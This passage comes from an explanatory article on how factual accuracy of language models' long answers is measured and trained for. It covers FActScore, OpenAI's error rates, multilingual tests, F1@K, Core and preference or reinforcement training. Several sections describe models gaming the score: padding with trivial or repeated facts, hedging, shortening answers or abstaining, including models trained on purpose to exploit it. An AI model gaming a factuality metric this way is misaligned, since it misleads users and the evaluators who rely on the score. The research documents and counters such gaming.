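OpenAI found that, without browsing, gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers, had an error rate of 3.7%, compared with 24.2% for o3. With browsing, the rates were 1.0% and 5.7%. The prompts and the judge were the same, so gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors than o3. But o3 was a weak baseline for this task, since the older GPT-4o had an error rate of 5.6% without browsing, much closer to that of gpt-5-thinking.

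It is tempting to compare the 3.7% with the 41.7% of ChatGPT's facts that failed in 2023, and to conclude that errors have fallen by 38 points. The two figures measure different things, however:

- OpenAI's judge can use the whole web, while the 2023 checkers used Wikipedia. In the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, a similar change was worth about 20 points.
- o3 leaves out irrelevant claims, which the 2023 score counts as failures. Dropping them would have raised ChatGPT's score by 6 points.
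- A fact without evidence was unsupported in 2023. OpenAI's judge can answer "unsure", and OpenAI does not explain how such claims affect the published rate.
- The judge is a language model instead of a person. If it finds the same mistaken web page as the model it is checking, it may confirm the mistake.

GPT-5 is surely far more accurate than the ChatGPT of 2023, but these two numbers can't show by how much.

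OpenAI compared a similar automatic grader, which it used on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with human judges. The grader and the humans agreed on 75% of claims. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the humans did. That is plausible, since a program can look up every claim without getting tired. But OpenAI gives no figures for the inspection and does not say whether the inspectors knew which verdict was the grader's. Inspecting only the disagreements also misses any errors that both the grader and the humans overlooked.

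OpenAI's more recent system cards have moved away from the FActScore prompts. The baseline safety tests in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) include no test of factual errors. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists one such test, based on cases flagged by users. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use the same approach. OpenAI takes conversations in which users reported a factual error by an earlier model and measures how often the new model makes any error or repeats the reported one. OpenAI gives no reason for the change, but an error rate of 1% with browsing leaves little room to show improvement. The new test is deliberately hard, and OpenAI warns that error rates on it are much higher than in normal use.

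### Other languages

Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) applied FActScore to nine languages in *Multi-FAct*. They asked models for biographies of the people who led each country in 2015, translated the answers into English with GPT-3.5, and checked them against English Wikipedia. They used Mistral 7B, a small model, to split the texts into facts, and judged the facts with the same model combined with the second test from the original estimator.

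To see whether translation distorts the score, they used GPT-4 to translate ChatGPT biographies from the 2023 study into each language and ran them through the same process. The last column shows how far the resulting score was above or below the human score, in percentage points. The other columns show factual precision in percent.

| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Estimator's bias |
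|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57 | 62 | 70 | +1.4 |
| Spanish | 57 | 63 | 70 | +1.4 |
| German | 57 | 63 | 66 | +0.7 |
| French | 59 | 61 | 64 | +0.4 |
| Swahili | 59 | 62 | 62 | +1.5 |
| Bengali | 12 | 58 | 36 | −2.7 |
| Arabic | 24 | 53 | 45 | −2.1 |
| Chinese | 40 | 49 | 43 | −4.0 |
| Korean | 18 | 48 | 45 | −0.9 |

GPT-4 was about as accurate in Spanish, German, French and Swahili as in English, though its English answers contained more correct facts. Its scores were 13 points lower in Chinese and 14 points lower in Korean than in English. The bias could explain about 5 of the 13 points for Chinese and all of the small gap in Bengali, but only about 2 of the 14 points for Korean.

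Most of the larger gaps therefore seem to come from the models. In Bengali, GPT-3.5 scored 12% and GPT-4 scored 58% with the same judge and source. The check used English Wikipedia for every language, so short local articles can't be the cause. A weaker judge would have raised all the scores by similar amounts. Without the second test, Mistral overrated the translated biographies by 15 to 18 points in each of the eight languages other than English.

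Local Wikipedias cause errors when they serve as the knowledge source. Shafayat and colleagues replaced the English articles with translations of the local ones and found larger errors for Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic than for French, Spanish and German. The errors grew as the articles got shorter. Even in a sample chosen for its long Swahili articles, those articles averaged 866 words, while the English articles on the same people averaged 5,003.

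Combining articles from several languages helped. The European languages together came close to matching English Wikipedia, but the Asian languages together were still off by about 20 points. Combining articles also requires several about the same person. Many local politicians have no English page, and if their only article is a short one in their own language, the estimator has little to check a biography against.

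## Precision without information, and training models on the score

FActScore doesn't penalise a model for leaving things out, so a model can raise its score by writing less about each person. It can also raise its score by declining to write about people it has little information about, because the average excludes abstentions.

Both effects can be large. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT would have scored about 80% instead of 58% if it had written only about the most frequently mentioned people. In the experiment by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o gained four points just by writing 100 words instead of 500.

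Min and colleagues acknowledge the problem and illustrate it with a short biography of Mary I of England. It covers her parents, her father's annulment of his marriage, her removal from the line of succession and her half-brother's accession in 1547. Its precision is high, but it omits how she returned to the succession and became queen.

The FActScore paper recommends reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score. The table gives all three figures for six of the models tested on biographies of 500 people, with ChatGPT as the judge. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the other three, with a refusal counted as zero facts.

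| Model | Answered (%) | Facts per answer | FActScore (%) | Supported facts per request | Unsupported facts per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.2 | 60.8 | 73.1 | 39 | 14 |
| ChatGPT | 84.2 | 37.0 | 71.6 | 22 | 9 |
| Alpaca 65B | 100.0 | 17.1 | 55.6 | 10 | 8 |
| InstructGPT | 99.8 | 27.7 | 52.8 | 15 | 13 |
| Alpaca 13B | 100.0 | 16.6 | 47.7 | 8 | 9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 76.6 | 50.9 | 46.6 | 18 | 21 |

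GPT-4 and ChatGPT have almost the same FActScore, but GPT-4 provides about 75% more supported facts per request. Alpaca 13B scores a point higher than Vicuna 13B, but Vicuna provides more than twice as many supported facts and more than twice as many unsupported ones. Which of the two is better depends on how much an error harms the reader.

### The length penalty in the released code

Min (2023) released code for the estimator that includes a penalty for very short texts, which is not in the paper's formula. The code multiplies the score of a text with *n* facts by

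$$\text{penalty}(n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n > \gamma \\ e^{\,1-\gamma/n} & \text{if } n \le \gamma \end{cases}$$

The default γ is 10 facts, or roughly two sentences. A biography with five facts, all supported, scores 37% instead of 100%, and one with a single fact scores almost zero. But a biography with 11 facts is not penalized, so the penalty deters one-sentence answers but doesn't affect a model that stops after three sentences.

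The code returns the score with and without the penalty. The published 2023 results don't include the penalty, so a terse model's score is comparable with them only if it also leaves the penalty out.

The code does not detect abstentions by default, so a refusal goes to the splitter like any other text. The optional general-purpose detector flags responses that begin with "I'm sorry" or contain "provide more". It will miss refusals that are worded differently, and it will discard a real biography that contains the second phrase. The documentation advises users to write a detector suited to their own model.

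### F1@K

A more thorough remedy is to score the amount of information as well. Wei and colleagues proposed a measure called F1@K in 2024, together with LongFact and SAFE. It is still in use: Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, use it to evaluate a program that corrects finished texts. Let *S* be the number of supported facts in a text, *n* the total number of facts, and *K* the number of supported facts that a good answer should contain. Then:

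$$P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

If no fact is supported, the score is zero.

F1@K can rank two answers in the opposite order from factual precision. Suppose *K* is 64. A short answer with 9 of 10 facts supported has a precision of 0.90 but a recall of only 0.14, so its F1@K is 0.24. A long answer with 45 of 60 facts supported has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.70, so its F1@K is 0.73.

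F1@K can also reward guessing. As long as *S* is below *K*, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*n* + *K*), and an extra fact raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the long answer, that threshold is 36%, so adding a fact with a 40% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. To raise its expected factual precision, the fact would need a chance above 75%. Once a text has *K* supported facts, recall can't rise any further and only precision matters.

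The choice of *K* is somewhat arbitrary. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set it to the median number of facts in the responses. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) objects that the standard for completeness then depends partly on the models being tested, although the right number of facts depends on the question. F1@K also ignores which facts are present, so a biography of Mary I could get full recall by including enough minor details about her household, even if it never explained how she became queen.

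### Weighting facts by importance

Jafari and colleagues build a list of reference facts from the knowledge source instead. A program retrieves documents about the subject, and a language model extracts facts from them. After the program has merged duplicates, a language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the subject. The program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, with adjustable weights, to get an importance score. Weighted recall is then

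$$R^{w} = \frac{\sum_k \text{imp}(f_k)\,\mathbb{1}[f_k \text{ is covered}]}{\sum_k \text{imp}(f_k)}$$

For example, suppose the list has one essential fact, rated 5 on both scales, and four minor ones, rated 2 on both. With equal weights, the essential fact has an importance of 2 and each minor fact 0.5. Plain recall is 20% for a text that contains only the essential fact and 80% for one that contains only the four minor facts, but weighted recall is 50% for both.

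The researchers tested six models on the 183 names from the 2023 study. Unweighted recall ranged from 3.0% for Qwen2.5 7B to 10.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and precision from 6.3% to 14.1% for the same two models. These precision figures are too low to be a believable measure of accuracy. GPT-4o mini scored 13.3%, whereas human checkers using the same encyclopedia found 58.3% of the 2023 ChatGPT's facts supported. Most rejected claims lacked evidence rather than contradicting it, and the reference lists averaged only 11.4 facts. The program therefore probably retrieved too little about each person, which would distort recall as well.

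Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. This holds for all six models on biographies, but on LongFact three of the six had higher recall than precision. Their other main finding is that models cover the few most important facts better than the full list. This second finding is probably more reliable than the first, because it compares results within the same set-up.

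### Trivial and repeated facts

Counting facts, with or without *K*, also gives credit for uninformative facts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography stating ten times that Joe Biden is human could get a perfect FActScore.

They trained models to exploit this. For five people, they wrote one text made of trivial statements and another that repeated easy facts and listed alternatives for uncertain ones. They used these as examples to generate many more such texts with Mistral 7B, and then trained Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2 to write the same way when asked for an ordinary biography. The test used 112 people:

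| Model and style | FActScore (%) | FActScore with Core (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, trivial facts | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4 | 5.4 |

With trivial facts, GPT-2 beat the normal Mistral by 28 points. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to know at least one fact about a person before it can repeat it.

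Core, the researchers' remedy, goes between the splitter and the judge. It first gives each claim a weight based on how surprising it is:

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

Here *H* is a list of statements that are true of nearly any subject, such as that the person exists, breathes or is famous. A language model estimates how likely each claim is given these statements. A claim that is 90% likely has a weight of about 0.1, and one that is 1% likely has a weight of 4.6. Core discards claims that follow directly from the list.

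Core then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. If a text yields both "Michael Collins was a pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11", Core can keep only the second. It also limits how many of the chosen claims can be splitting errors that the original sentence doesn't imply. The judge checks only the claims that remain.

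Core also removes the benefit of hedging by choosing the more specific claim. A writer who claims that a coin landed both heads and tails scores zero instead of half marks, because Core keeps only the combined claim, which is false.

In another test, the researchers made about half of the supported facts in normal biographies false and then added trivial or repeated sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but they never scored higher with Core.

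However, Core depends on language models to judge how surprising claims are and whether one implies another, and Jiang and colleagues warn that other tricks may still inflate its scores. They tested whether it penalises bad texts, but not whether its scores agree with human ones. Core can also lower the scores of normal texts. On medical questions, with SAFE as the underlying metric, the score for Mistral's normal answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Core doesn't measure recall either, so a biography containing only one surprising, true fact still scores 100%.

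A cruder trick works on some other automatic metrics. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added empty phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries. This raised scores on several specialised metrics by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1, about as much as correcting a real error did. A metric that prompted GPT-4o mini was much less affected, and FActScore's ChatGPT judge works in a similar way. But a better judge would not stop the tricks that Jiang and colleagues used, because the trivial facts are true.

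### Training on preference pairs

Jiang and colleagues were concerned about this because other researchers had already begun to train models on FActScore. In the best-known example, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and scored them with the estimator. For each person, they compared all 45 pairs of biographies and used the higher-scoring one in each pair as the preferred text, so they needed no human labels.

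They then trained models with direct preference optimisation, which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where π(*y*) is the probability that the model in training gives to a text and π₀(*y*) is the probability before this training. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred text *y_w* more likely, relative to where it started, and the rejected text *y_l* less likely. The constant β controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

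A second version needs no reference text. It turns each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and samples 20 answers from a model. The claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one, on the theory that consistent answers are more likely to be correct.

Tian and colleagues report the number of correct and incorrect facts per biography for 59 other people, so readers can tell whether a higher score came from fewer errors or less content. The table also includes DoLa, a training-free method from Chuang and colleagues. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and DoLa favours words that become more likely between an earlier layer and the last.

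| Model | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, starting point | 13.8 | 12.2 | 56.8 |
| … trained on FActScore | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81.2 |
| … trained on its own confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78.3 |
| … with DoLa | 11.8 | 3.8 | 75.4 |
| Llama 2, starting point | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1 |
| … trained on FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5 |
| … trained on confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6 |
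| … with DoLa | 13.4 | 5.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat, starting point | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8 |
| … trained on FActScore | 19.9 | 4.1 | 83.1 |
| … trained on confidence | 20.9 | 4.8 | 81.2 |
| … with DoLa | 21.0 | 5.2 | 80.2 |

Training on FActScore reduced errors in all three models without reducing the number of correct facts. Llama 1's biographies got shorter, from about 26 statements to 19, but only because it made fewer false ones. Training on confidence cut errors by a similar amount in the first two models, but it also reduced Llama 1's correct facts by about a quarter.

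With DoLa, Llama 1 produced fewer errors but also fewer correct facts, and Llama 2 produced slightly more of both. Only Llama 2 Chat clearly improved, with more correct facts and fewer errors.

Tian and colleagues used the estimator both to train and to grade these models, so they also asked people to check some of the Llama 1 biographies. The human score rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, while the estimator's score rose from 66.9% to 92.1%. The estimator scored both models too high, but the human check confirmed the improvement.

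This check can't rule out that the trained models padded their biographies with more trivial facts, which human checkers would also mark as correct. The researchers did notice that the trained models wrote simpler sentences and that some of their biographies were not in chronological order. These biographies are still far from the empty texts that Jiang and colleagues produced on purpose.

*FLAME* (2024) also builds preference pairs from the FActScores of ten biographies per person. The benefits may not extend far beyond biographies. In *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024), nearly every preference method improved Llama 3 8B's FActScore on biographies, but nearly all did poorly on other tasks, including open-ended questions and questions with false premises.

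### Reinforcement learning

Preference pairs come from a fixed set of texts. In online reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for each new text it writes during training, so it has many more chances to find weaknesses in the metric. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta rewarded only factuality in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), the model learned to give much shorter and less detailed answers.

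Rewarding detail as well led to a different problem. Asked who Leon Wildes is, one model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues therefore combined three rewards:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total number, both counted with VeriScore. The first term is close to factual precision, and the second rewards each additional supported claim less than the one before. The third depends on whether a language model judges the answer better overall than one from a reference model. λ and μ weight the last two terms. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

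In the F1@K example, the first term is 0.82 for the short answer (9 of 10) and 0.74 for the long one (45 of 60). If the two answers are otherwise equally good, the long one earns the higher reward whenever λ is above about 0.05, so λ largely determines whether the model learns to be brief or thorough.

VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for this kind of training. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. For each question, the model writes several answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

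On six sets of questions, including biographies, precision rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points and the number of supported claims by 23%. The number of errors must therefore have fallen while the answers became more informative. A language model also rated the new answers above the original model's more than half the time.

These are the best results here for reducing errors without losing content, but the final test used the original version of VeriScore, so the reward and the test share most of their weaknesses. Unlike Core, neither removes obvious or overlapping claims. The comparison with a reference answer should discourage the worst padding, since a judge is unlikely to prefer a list of trivial facts.

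*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training. It also rewards general quality and penalizes excessive length, whereas Chen and colleagues reward detail.

*Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model so that users can request a level of factual precision in the prompt. The training examples are answers about 500 subjects, each written for a target level. A cautious user can ask for a few reliable facts, and someone who plans to check everything can ask for more.
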